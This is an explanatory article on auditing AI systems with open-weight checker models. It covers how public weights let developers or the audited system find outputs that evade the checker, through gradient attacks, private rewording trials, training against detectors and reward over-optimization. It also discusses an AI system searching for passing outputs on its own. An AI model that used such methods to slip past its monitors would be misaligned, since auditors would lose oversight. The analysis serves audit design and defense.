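# Auditing AI Systems with Open-Weight Checkers: How Public Weights Help the Audited System Evade the Check

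## What is an open-weight checker, and why use one to audit an AI system?

An open-weight checker is an AI model that anyone can download and run to score or flag another AI system's outputs. Developers publish such models mainly for content moderation, which means screening chatbot replies and users' posts against a platform's rules. An auditor can use the same model to test whether an AI system meets a stated standard. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines an algorithmic audit similarly, as someone other than the system's maker measuring its output against a norm. A widely used AI system produces far more text than people can read, so auditors need a model to check most of it.

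Public weights also create a weakness, because the developer of the audited system can download the checker and search in private for outputs that it wrongly passes. A capable enough audited system might do the same on its own initiative.

### From output to verdict

Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant that must not give customers personal investment advice. The assistant is the audited system, and each reply it writes is an output. The checker reads each reply and gives it a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the reply is more likely to break the rule. The auditor sets a threshold in advance, say 0.5. A reply that scores 0.5 or more gets the verdict "flag", and any other reply gets "pass".

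Now take 1,000 replies, and suppose that human experts have gone through all of them and found 100 that break the rule. The checker might sort them like this:

| | Checker flags | Checker passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 replies that break the rule | 90 | 10 |
| 900 acceptable replies | 18 | 882 |

The evasion rate is the share of outputs that should be flagged but that the checker passes, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the checker flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. At 0.3, the checker might miss only 4 bad replies but flag 72 good ones, and the bank's staff would have to review 168 flagged replies instead of 108.

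Suppose the assistant's bad replies change in a way that the checker often misses, so that 60 of the 100 now pass. The evasion rate has risen from 10% to 60%, but the false-positive rate is still 2%, and the number of flags has fallen from 108 to 58. An auditor who looks only at the flags would conclude that the assistant has improved. To discover the evasion rate, someone must independently establish which replies broke the rule, which is the laborious work the checker was supposed to save.

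How easily the audited side could cause such a change depends partly on its access to the checker. A checker's weights are the learned numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its behavior. A model is open-weight when anyone can download and run those numbers; Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Someone who has the weights has white-box access. They can run the checker as often as they like, unobserved, and compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score. Someone with black-box access can only submit text and see the verdict, and the checker's operator can log, limit or block those queries.

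### A real example: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released an open-weight checker called gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. OpenAI made both by further training its general-purpose open models, gpt-oss, and licensed both for anyone to use, modify and deploy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the rules behind the labels, so changing a rule means retraining the classifier. The new models take a written policy and the content to classify each time they run, and return a conclusion and their reasoning. The content can be a user's message, an AI system's reply or a whole conversation.

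For the bank's assistant, the auditor would write a policy that defines personal investment advice, describes what breaks the rule and what does not, and adds a few borderline examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The checker's answer can be just a 0 or a 1, or it can include the number of the broken rule, a stated confidence level and a short rationale.

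The wording of the policy therefore largely sets the threshold. OpenAI's sample spam policy allows a single promotional message in a fitting context but not an unsolicited one, and an auditor who wanted a stricter check would edit that line. The model still computes a probability for each possible token before picking one, so anyone who has the weights can see how close the checker came to outputting 1 when it output 0.

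OpenAI's technical report for the release, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), recommends using the models to classify content against a provided policy and advises against using them as the chatbot that end users talk to. In the hardest test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. By OpenAI's own figures, the 120b model was correct on 46.3% of inputs and the 20b model on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the in-house tool whose approach the public models copy. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, that the models are slow and costly to run on everything, and that their written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules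 that are not in the policy. An auditor should treat this reasoning as a lead to follow up, since it may not accurately reflect why the model decided as it did.

In the technical report, OpenAI calls robustness to jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its own refusals) "less important" for these models because it recommends them only for internal use. That is reasonable if no one chats with the models, but robustness matters in an audit because the text the checker reads comes from the party with the most to gain from a pass. The closest relevant test measured whether a user's message could override the instructions in the system message, where OpenAI's guide says to put the policy. The 120b model followed its instructions in 72.8% of cases and the 20b model in 51.2%, both somewhat worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. The test used short tricks with a fixed phrase, so it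 doesn't give an evasion rate for a real audit, but it does suggest that the models had no special hardening against the content they judge.

### Why an auditor would want one

An auditor could instead pay to use a stronger closed model, which runs on its developer's servers and is available only through an API, a connection for sending inputs and receiving outputs. There are three reasons to prefer an open-weight model.

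An open-weight checker need not come from the developer under audit, which is useful because language models tend to be lenient with their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge one another's outputs against criteria that a program could verify. For criteria that an output had failed, they compared how often each judge marked them as met in its own outputs and in those of unrelated models. On programming tasks, gpt-oss-120b made this mistake about 6 times as often with its own outputs, and GPT-5 about 20 times as often. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, and a ratio between two small error rates can easily be large, so these ratios make the bias look worse than it is. On medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b showed no such bias. But the leniency often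 extended to other models of the same family, which makes gpt-oss-safeguard a doubtful choice for auditing OpenAI's systems.

Hiding who wrote an answer does not eliminate this bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that withholding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. However, *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) found that no judge favoured its own agents when three models judged AI agents built on those same models, using explicit criteria for what counted as unsafe. The bias appears to depend on the task, and an auditor seldom knows beforehand whether a given task will produce it. A closed model from a rival company would also avoid the conflict of interest, but the audit would then depend on the rival's terms of service. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and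 Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or forbid certain competitive uses, in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

Anyone can also rerun the check if the auditor publishes the policy, the outputs and the settings. The audited developer, a regulator or a journalist can download the same checker and see whether they get the same flags. With a closed checker, they would have to take the auditor's word or pay the provider for access, if the provider still offers the model. Reruns will not always match exactly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities a model computes shift slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing at the same time. These shifts can flip the verdict on a reply close to the threshold, so settling a dispute over a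 single verdict may take several runs.

The remaining advantage is that nobody can change the checker unnoticed. Models behind an API do change. Facchini had models from several providers decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise a year later. Of the four models in the first round, the providers had by then retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route he used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. Facchini was studying models as the object of an audit, but a checker behind an API could change in the same ways, and its verdicts from different years would then not be comparable. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way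 to detect such changes from outside and found that none of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

Facchini expressly exempts open-weight models, but only those that an organisation runs itself. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies hosted for others. Most of the endpoints served such models, so the count does not show that closed models are more stable. But because a hosted model may change, an auditor who wants a fixed checker has to keep a copy of the weights and run that copy.

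### What the auditor gives up

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score on a common index. A closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both analyses compare public releases, so a developer auditing its own unreleased model with an open-weight checker may face a wider gap.

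A three-month lag is a modest handicap, but purpose-built checkers lag much further behind because they are small and their developers rarely update them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asked for the exact set of rules the conversation broke. The test has three levels. In the first, the rules are independent; in the second, some rules make exceptions to others; and in the third, the whole policy uses invented concepts.

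| Share of cases with exactly the right rules | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight, general-purpose) | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

Much of the difficulty comes from handling a long policy all at once. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%, not far below GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. Kimi K2.6 (middle row) was not designed as a checker, but with the policy in its prompt it came close to the closed model. An auditor who can afford to run a large general-purpose model gives up rather little by using only models with public weights.

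The small checkers can miss a lot of harmful content even when nobody is trying to evade them. Zhou and colleagues collected 275 workplace tasks whose instructions included something harmful, such as a request for a legal memo that plays down a client's legal risks. The 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 50.5% of them, while three closed general-purpose models caught between 88% and 92%. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless tasks gpt-oss-safeguard would have flagged, so part of the gap could come from a more lenient setting. The models were also judging instructions to an AI system, whereas an audit would mostly judge outputs.

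### The argument against public weights

A weak checker misses things by accident, and an auditor can measure how often and allow for it. The objection to public weights is that they let the audited side produce misses on purpose, after the auditor has finished measuring. It has four premises:

1. The checker's weights are public.
2. Having the weights makes it easier to find outputs that the checker wrongly passes than submitting queries and seeing verdicts would.
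3. The audited side can use the weights in this way, whether that means the people who train the audited system or the system itself.
4. What the audited side finds also works on the checker that the auditor actually deploys.

If all four hold, the evasion rate in the audit will be higher than the auditor measured beforehand on ordinary outputs, and the auditor will not be able to tell from the flags alone.

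The first premise is true by definition of an open-weight checker. The second and third are claims about what attackers can do and need evidence. The fourth seems trivially true if the auditor deploys the public model unaltered. Even then, the audited side may not know everything, because with a model like gpt-oss-safeguard the policy is separate from the weights, and the auditor can keep the policy's wording secret.

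Most proposed remedies target the fourth premise. The auditor can train the public model further and keep the new weights private (a private fine-tune), combine the verdicts of several checkers (an ensemble), or secretly pick a checker from a pool and replace it on a schedule (rotation). Private fine-tunes and rotation both rely on secrecy, and outsiders cannot rerun a verdict if the auditor will not release the weights. That drawback is part of why experts disagree about whether to release classifiers at all, and why some have proposed confidential audits.

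## What do the weights give an attacker that queries do not?

An attacker who has the checker's weights can compute its gradients and test it for mistakes in private. In an audit, the attacker is usually the developer of the audited system. Querying a hidden checker can uncover the same mistakes, but it is slower, and the checker's operator can see the queries.

### Calculating the right changes

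The easiest checker to analyse is a linear one. It represents an output as a list of numbers, x, called features (how often certain words occur, for instance), multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a linear checker uses 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.1 without altering what matters about the output. Changing one feature moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the features with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. All 1,000 changes then lower the score, for a total drop of 1.0. The gradient of a linear checker is its list of weights, so anyone who downloads the checker can see which way to change each feature.

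An attacker who doesn't know the signs could change each feature up or down at random, but most of those changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, and it would rise as often as it fell. If an output scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the informed attacker gets it through by changing just over 400 features. An attacker making random changes would need more than 1,000 attempts on average to lower the score by even 0.1.

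This argument goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the weights have average size m, changing each of n features by ε can move the score by εmn. The total therefore grows with the number of features, even if each change stays the same size. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on altered images that people could still read. A deeper digit-recognition network got 89.4% of its altered images wrong. Training that network on images with random noise gave it almost no protection, as the arithmetic would suggest, because random noise rarely lines up with the weights.

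Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that deep networks were vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly around any input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the explanation fails for deep networks, but the attack still works on them. A deep network's gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes to the input, but is less reliable for large ones.

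Queries can reveal the direction too. If the linear checker returns its scores, an attacker can change one feature at a time and learn all 1,000 signs from about 1,000 queries. Pass-or-flag verdicts carry less information, but Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that an attacker can reconstruct a linear classifier's boundary through queries. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, 2010) extends that result to a broader family of classifiers. The weights therefore make the search easier, but they seldom reveal anything an attacker could not have learned otherwise.

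In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) measured how many queries an attacker saves by using gradients against a small image classifier. An attack that used gradients needed about 7 queries on average to cause a mistake, while one that saw only the model's outputs needed about 63. After adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, the averages were 21 and 72. Both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials on both versions of the classifier, so hiding its weights would not have stopped an attacker but would have required between three and ten times as many queries.

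### Why text is harder

An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes two resulting problems: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and gradients apply to continuous changes, while changes to text are discrete. An attacker can still use the gradient to estimate which word replacements might help, but the estimate is often wrong because replacing a whole word is a large change.

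Researchers therefore disagree about how much gradients help with text. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random, and points out that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. If that were true of attacks on checkers, publishing the weights would do the auditor little harm.

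But Rando and his co-authors are mostly concerned with attacks on chatbots, which are difficult partly because no formula defines a harmful answer, so the attacker has no clear quantity to optimise. A checker removes that difficulty because it produces a score, which the attacker can try to lower. Rando and his co-authors call it straightforward to optimise attacks against classifiers, though the discreteness of text remains a problem.

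Tests on text classifiers support this. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), ready-made jailbreak prompts got past fine-tuned safety classifiers 1% of the time, and an automated search using only queries succeeded 3.3% of the time. Gradient-based attacks did get through, and Leong calls them the main threat that the experiments could demonstrate. The classifiers in the gradient tests were small, and the query-only search had a reduced budget, so the real gap may be narrower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an evaluation of 15 attack techniques in which optimisation-based attacks could make larger judge models pass every harmful output.

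Gradient attacks on text tend to produce gibberish. A bank's assistant can't send customers investment advice followed by a string of nonsense, and an auditor who read a few of the passed replies would notice. A developer would more likely want fluent replies that pass, and could get them by having a language model reword a reply many times and keeping the versions with low scores. This requires a checker to test the versions on, but no gradients.

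### Trials that nobody sees

Suppose that 1 in 100 rewordings of a rule-breaking reply gets past a fixed checker. A developer with a private copy will need about 100 trials on average to find one, and 300 trials give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer also sees the scores, and can discard any version that passes only narrowly and might fail on the auditor's hardware. If the auditor keeps the checker's written policy secret, the developer has to guess its wording, which makes the private tests a less accurate guide to the auditor's results.

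If the checker is hidden, the developer has to submit those same 100 versions to the auditor, who sees about 99 flags. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) proposes a simple way to count the cost:

cost = (all queries × cost of a query) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

If an attacker makes 100 queries at one cent each, and 99 are flagged at a cost of $50 each in lost accounts and unwanted attention, the search costs $1 + 99 × $50 = $4,951. The same search on a private copy costs $1, because flags there have no consequences.

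Flagged queries can get an attacker's account suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models partly because submitting harmful text for judging often led to suspensions. An attacker can get past hidden classifiers with queries alone, but in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) this took about 660,000 queries in one case and set off many flags.

Even a simple monitor can use such traces. Eykholt and colleagues added three to their image classifier, each checking for runs of very similar queries. The query-only attack succeeded in all 100 trials without a monitor, and in 8 to 34 with one in place. A patient attacker could still get through, but had to send many more queries and guess how far back the monitor checked.

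The same paper argues that researchers are too quick to assume that attackers have a model's weights. In a real system, an attacker would normally have to break in or exploit a leak to get them, and ordinary security measures might stop the attack at that stage. This is a fair criticism of the research on adversarial examples, but the developer of an open-weight checker has already published the weights, so an attacker doesn't need to steal them.

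Criminals have paid for private trials of this kind. From at least 2009 until 2016, a service called Scan4you let malware writers check whether antivirus programs would detect their files. Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, but Scan4you promised not to. It had thousands of users, one of whom tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. In May 2025, Dutch, American and Finnish authorities shut down a similar service, AVCheck. Criminals want to know beforehand whether virus scanners will detect their malware, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. Anyone who downloads an open-weight checker can run the equivalent test privately, legally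 and for free.

### When an attempt pays

A developer who can't rehearse has to decide whether to risk it. Let e be the checker's evasion rate for the kind of output the developer plans to use, G the gain if the output passes, and L the loss if the auditor catches the attempt. An attempt pays on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

e·G > (1 − e)·L, which rearranges to e > L/(G + L)

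If the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from a pass (L = 4G), the evasion rate has to be above 80% for an attempt to be worthwhile.

| Evasion rate | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35G | 2.60G | −2.25G |
| 0.80 | 0.80G | 0.80G | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90G | 0.40G | +0.50G |

At these stakes, a checker that misses 35% of bad outputs is still enough to make a developer expect to lose by cheating. But this holds only if the developer is unsure whether an output will pass. A developer with a copy of the exact checker and policy can test outputs in advance and submit only those that pass. The chance of evading the check, e, is then close to 1, whatever the checker's average evasion rate.

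Even partial knowledge is valuable. Suppose the developer has found a style of reply that the checker misses either 90% or 35% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 62.5%, so a cautious developer would not try it. If the developer learns from private trials which figure is right, it can go ahead if the figure is 90%, for an average profit of 0.5G, and drop the idea if it is 35%.

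The size of L depends on how the auditor responds to a flag. Audited systems often produce bad outputs by accident, so an auditor may well treat a flagged reply as an ordinary error and ask the developer to fix it, which makes L small. At L = G/4, an attempt is worthwhile once e exceeds 20%, so a checker with a 35% evasion rate no longer deters attempts. A secret checker therefore deters evasion only if the auditor investigates flags and can impose a substantial penalty.

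An audit usually covers many outputs. If a developer needs 20 bad replies to pass and each has an independent 90% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 12% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because checkers tend to repeat their mistakes on similar text. But a developer with the weights can avoid the problem by testing all 20 replies in advance.

### Does publicity matter if checkers are weak anyway?

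Hiding a checker's weights would achieve little if anyone could write something that gets past it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) suggests that many checkers are nearly that easy to evade. Young tested ten publicly available guard models (checkers for conversations with chatbots) on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public datasets, but Young created 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as routine professional business. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts, but it had judged just 56.2% of the public ones correctly.

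Young didn't use the models' weights to write the new prompts. The comparison also has some weaknesses. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, while nearly all the new ones were supposed to be harmful, so the two percentages cover different mixes of prompts. This doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because Young's totals imply that it also caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. A bigger concern is that Young designed the new prompts to be hard, and whether some are harmful is debatable. Many human moderators would allow one of the samples, a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).

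At face value, the result means Qwen3Guard missed about two thirds of the new prompts. If L = 4G, that is below the 80% success rate at which an attempt becomes worthwhile. But prompts framed as corporate business got past the ten models 87.3% of the time on average, so an attacker who knew this could expect to gain from using them without downloading a checker.

Other checkers have held up better. In *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival method, the 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught between 79% and 98% of the harmful cases in eight sets of attacks, though every method listed scored zero on a ninth. The sets came from techniques for getting past chatbots' refusals, such as PAIR and TAP, so the result doesn't show how the checker would cope with an attacker targeting it specifically. Attackers who adapt to their target do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr,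 Carlini and colleagues got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 paper, also casts doubt on the general-purpose and specialised models used as judges. It compared the verdicts of four well-known safety judges with 6,642 human labels for chatbot outputs, most of them produced under attack. On outputs split evenly between harmful and harmless, the judges did little better than guessing, and moving the threshold didn't help. The test was harder than a normal audit because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right.

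Many of the errors in that study were also false alarms, which would raise an audit's false-positive rate, not its evasion rate. They arose partly because some attacks generate many outputs and keep whatever a judge scores as harmful, so they accumulate the judge's mistakes. On one chatbot, the attack that looked most successful was the least successful once the researchers corrected for this. By the same logic, a developer who generated many outputs and kept those with the lowest harm scores would accumulate the opposite mistakes, bad outputs that the judge lets through.

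An attacker can exploit some weaknesses without any search. In *Context Over Content* (2026), researchers added a sentence to three judges' instructions warning that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained or shut down. The judges' detection of unsafe content fell by up to 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%, and their written reasoning never mentioned the warning. In an audit, the auditor writes the instructions, so a developer would have to put the warning in its system's outputs, where it might be less effective. For *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on model judges, reviewed 45 in detail, and also concluded that the judges have significant vulnerabilities.

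Attackers outside the laboratory often prefer simple methods. Eykholt and colleagues describe a study of a working detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The study found a few pages that seemed designed to fool the detector, but their makers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published attack. A developer facing a checker as weak as the worst of Young's guard models would have no reason to use a more sophisticated method.

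Publishing the weights therefore hurts an auditor most when the checker is good. If a checker already misses 90% of the outputs a developer wants to get through, the developer will try at L = 4G whether or not the weights are public. If it misses 35%, the developer will hold back as long as the checker is secret, but will have no reason to once the weights are public. The difference is largest for classifiers like the ones Leong tested. At a 3.3% success rate, a blind attempt is worthwhile only if the loss from getting caught is less than about 3.4% of the gain from passing, so almost any penalty would deter a developer who could not rehearse.

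## Could the audited system exploit the weights itself?

Public weights can also help the audited system itself produce replies that pass the check, so nobody has to test them one by one. This could happen in three ways. A developer could deliberately train the system against the checker. Ordinary training could unintentionally push the system towards whatever the checker passes. Or the system could search for passing outputs on its own while it works.

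### What each route requires

| | Deliberate training | Unintended drift | Search by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the checker | The developer knows or guesses which one the auditor uses | Nobody needs to know; training only has to use the same checker or a similar one | The system knows or guesses which one the auditor uses |
| Weights and computing power | Enough to score many replies during training | The same | A copy of the weights, a machine to run it on, and access to both while working |
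| Room to vary the output | Any change that still serves the developer's purpose | Any change that training rewards | Any change that still completes the task |
| Motive | The gain from passing outweighs the expected penalty | None | Some goal that a pass would serve |

The audited system needs a reply that passes the check and still serves its purpose, so it helps to have many ways to vary the output. The bank's assistant can recommend a fund in thousands of wordings, and the checker will probably miss some of them. The assistant has far fewer options if the customer needs a specific figure or phrase that reveals the advice.

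Computing power is a minor obstacle. At half a byte per weight, the 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard takes up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. Scoring eight replies to each of 10,000 customer questions for training requires 80,000 verdicts, far too many to request unnoticed from a hidden checker. A private copy can produce them in a few days at most, and the only expense is electricity.

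### Training a system to pass on purpose

Evidence on deliberate training comes from related research on detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) tuned language models to evade such detectors, and the models' texts became much harder to detect. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For a model with 7 billion weights, the AUROC of one of OpenAI's detectors fell from 0.84 to 0.63 with little loss of fluency, and to 0.30 when the researchers accepted a larger loss.

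Detectors that the researchers had not tuned against also got worse. This suggests that a developer could benefit from training against a different checker from the one used in the audit. Some of the detectors in the study were commercial products, so a developer may not need public weights if it can get enough scores from the checker. Nicks and colleagues advised people to stop relying on detectors of this kind.

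Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) responded in part to that advice in *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*. They repeated the tuning on another small model, Mistral-7B, and added a detector that compares writing styles. Their other two detectors, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, rely on the probability a language model assigns to each word.

| AUROC on Mistral-7B's texts | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
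|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| After tuning against FastDetectGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| After tuning against StyleDetect | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Tuning against FastDetectGPT made both detectors that use word probabilities ineffective but barely affected StyleDetect. Tuning against StyleDetect did not help the texts evade any of the three detectors. The paper's text describes the other two as doing worse after this tuning, but their figures in its table went up, so the tuned texts became easier to catch.

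The paper doesn't list which features of style survived. StyleDetect uses a neural network to turn a text into a list of numbers representing its style, then measures how close those numbers are to the numbers for a known machine-written text. The features the network picks up stayed nearly the same, whether they are punctuation, sentence length or something harder to name. Rivera Soto and colleagues suspect that style resists tuning because human styles conflict. For example, if one person writes only in capitals and another only in lower case, a model can't move towards both.

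In one of their examples, the tuning turned a chatty comment about a television series, which had opened with "I know, right?", into a clipped one ending in "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative." A person would be unlikely to find the second version more human, though FastDetectGPT had scored texts like it as more human.

The result has limits, several of which the paper reports. StyleDetect needs at least one sample of machine writing for comparison, and in the test above that sample came from the same model before tuning. In a wider set of tests, the researchers gave it 100 machine-written samples, none produced by the methods under test, and it could still recognise the tuned model's writing from about five texts.

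The researchers also built a stronger attack, a rewriting model that imitates individual human authors. Every detector they tried, including StyleDetect, failed when given only one rewritten text, but recovered when given more texts from the same source. The detectors needed about 50 texts for Reddit comments, from which the rewriting model had learned its styles, and five for blog posts.

The reason is statistical. Suppose δ measures how much the machine's texts differ from human ones overall, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. By a formula that Rivera Soto and colleagues take from earlier work, the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of ε is roughly

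n = (1/δ²) · log(2/(1 − ε))

A detector would need about 12 texts to reach an AUROC of 0.9 if δ is 0.5, but about 300 if δ is 0.1. The paper concludes that people should judge a source by many texts instead of one, and repeats the earlier advice against relying on detection. The limitations it lists all make detection harder to evade, because the rewriting model needs samples of human writing, takes extra computing and can distort the meaning of a text.

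The two studies are fairly consistent. Tuning against one detector also weakens others that use similar features, but it may barely affect a detector that uses different ones. Sharing features isn't always enough, since the model tuned against FastDetectGPT failed to evade two older detectors that also use word probabilities. Neither an auditor nor a developer can therefore assume that training against a public checker will defeat every other checker.

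Neither study tested a checker that looks for broken rules, and this difference probably helps the auditor in one way and hurts in another. A model tuned against a detector of machine-written text can change nearly anything about its text, because the text will still be machine-written. The bank's assistant has less freedom because its reply still has to contain the advice. But StyleDetect wouldn't help the bank's auditor, who already knows which system wrote the replies. The auditor would need a feature of rule-breaking that tuning doesn't change. The advice itself is the obvious candidate, but the auditor uses a checker because nobody has time to read the replies for it.

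An AUROC of 0.18 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so FastDetectGPT generally rated the tuned texts as more human than real human texts. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed the detector's verdicts and reached an AUROC of 0.82. Similarly, an auditor might become suspicious if a system's replies suddenly scored much lower than ordinary acceptable replies. A careful developer would avoid this by stopping the training once the system's bad replies scored about the same as good ones.

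Whether a developer would do any of this depends, as before, on how the gain compares with the penalty. Training is riskier than privately testing a few replies, because it involves more staff and leaves behind code and records. An auditor with the power to demand those records could find them, but they would be hard to interpret, because a developer can run almost the same training for a legitimate reason.

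### Drifting towards whatever passes

Suppose the developer of the bank's assistant wants it to stop giving investment advice. The developer could use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, with a model that scores each reply to provide the reward. An open-weight checker is a natural choice because it is free and already detects investment advice. If the auditor later picks the same checker, the audit will measure the same score that the assistant was trained to improve, and neither the developer nor the auditor may realise it.

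The 1,000 replies from the first section show how this can go wrong. The checker passed 892 of them, including 10 of the 100 that broke the rule. If the developer trains the assistant to write only the kinds of reply that passed, in the same proportions, the share of replies that break the rule falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the checker misses all the remaining violations, so the evasion rate rises from 10% to 100%.

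Now suppose customers enjoy getting investment advice and rate those replies highly. The developer also trains on customer ratings, and each round doubles the odds of a violation that the checker passes. The share of replies that break the rule rises to 2.2%, 4.3%, 8.3% and then 15.4% after four rounds, which is higher than before the developer did anything. The checker never flags a reply. Real training is messier, because a system never copies exactly the kinds of reply it is rewarded for and a checker's verdicts vary a little, but it still pushes the system in the same direction.

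Researchers call the last stage over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the point beyond which raising the training score strictly lowers the true score. It can happen even without a competing pressure such as customer ratings, because any learned score partly measures quality and partly reflects error. Early in training, writing better replies is usually the easiest way to raise the score. Once the easy improvements run out, more and more of the gain comes from replies that the scoring model overrates.

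In the standard demonstration, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided the cost of human judges by using a fixed model instead and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, then trained another system with the smaller models' scores as the reward. As training went on, the system's true score rose at first and then fell, even though its reward kept rising.

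They plotted the true score against how far the system had moved from its starting point, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, K. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the true score first rises like the square root of K. A simple curve with this shape, writing d for √K, is

true score = d(α − βd)

where α stands for how fast quality improves at first and β for how quickly the errors catch up. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10. The developer sees only the reward, which doesn't reveal when the peak has passed. To find the peak, someone has to judge a sample of the replies independently.

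*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that larger scoring models led to higher true scores, while the size of the system being trained made little difference. The second finding is based on only two system sizes, and much larger systems might behave differently. If it holds, training a very capable system doesn't necessarily increase a developer's risk of drift, but using a small public checker to supply the reward does.

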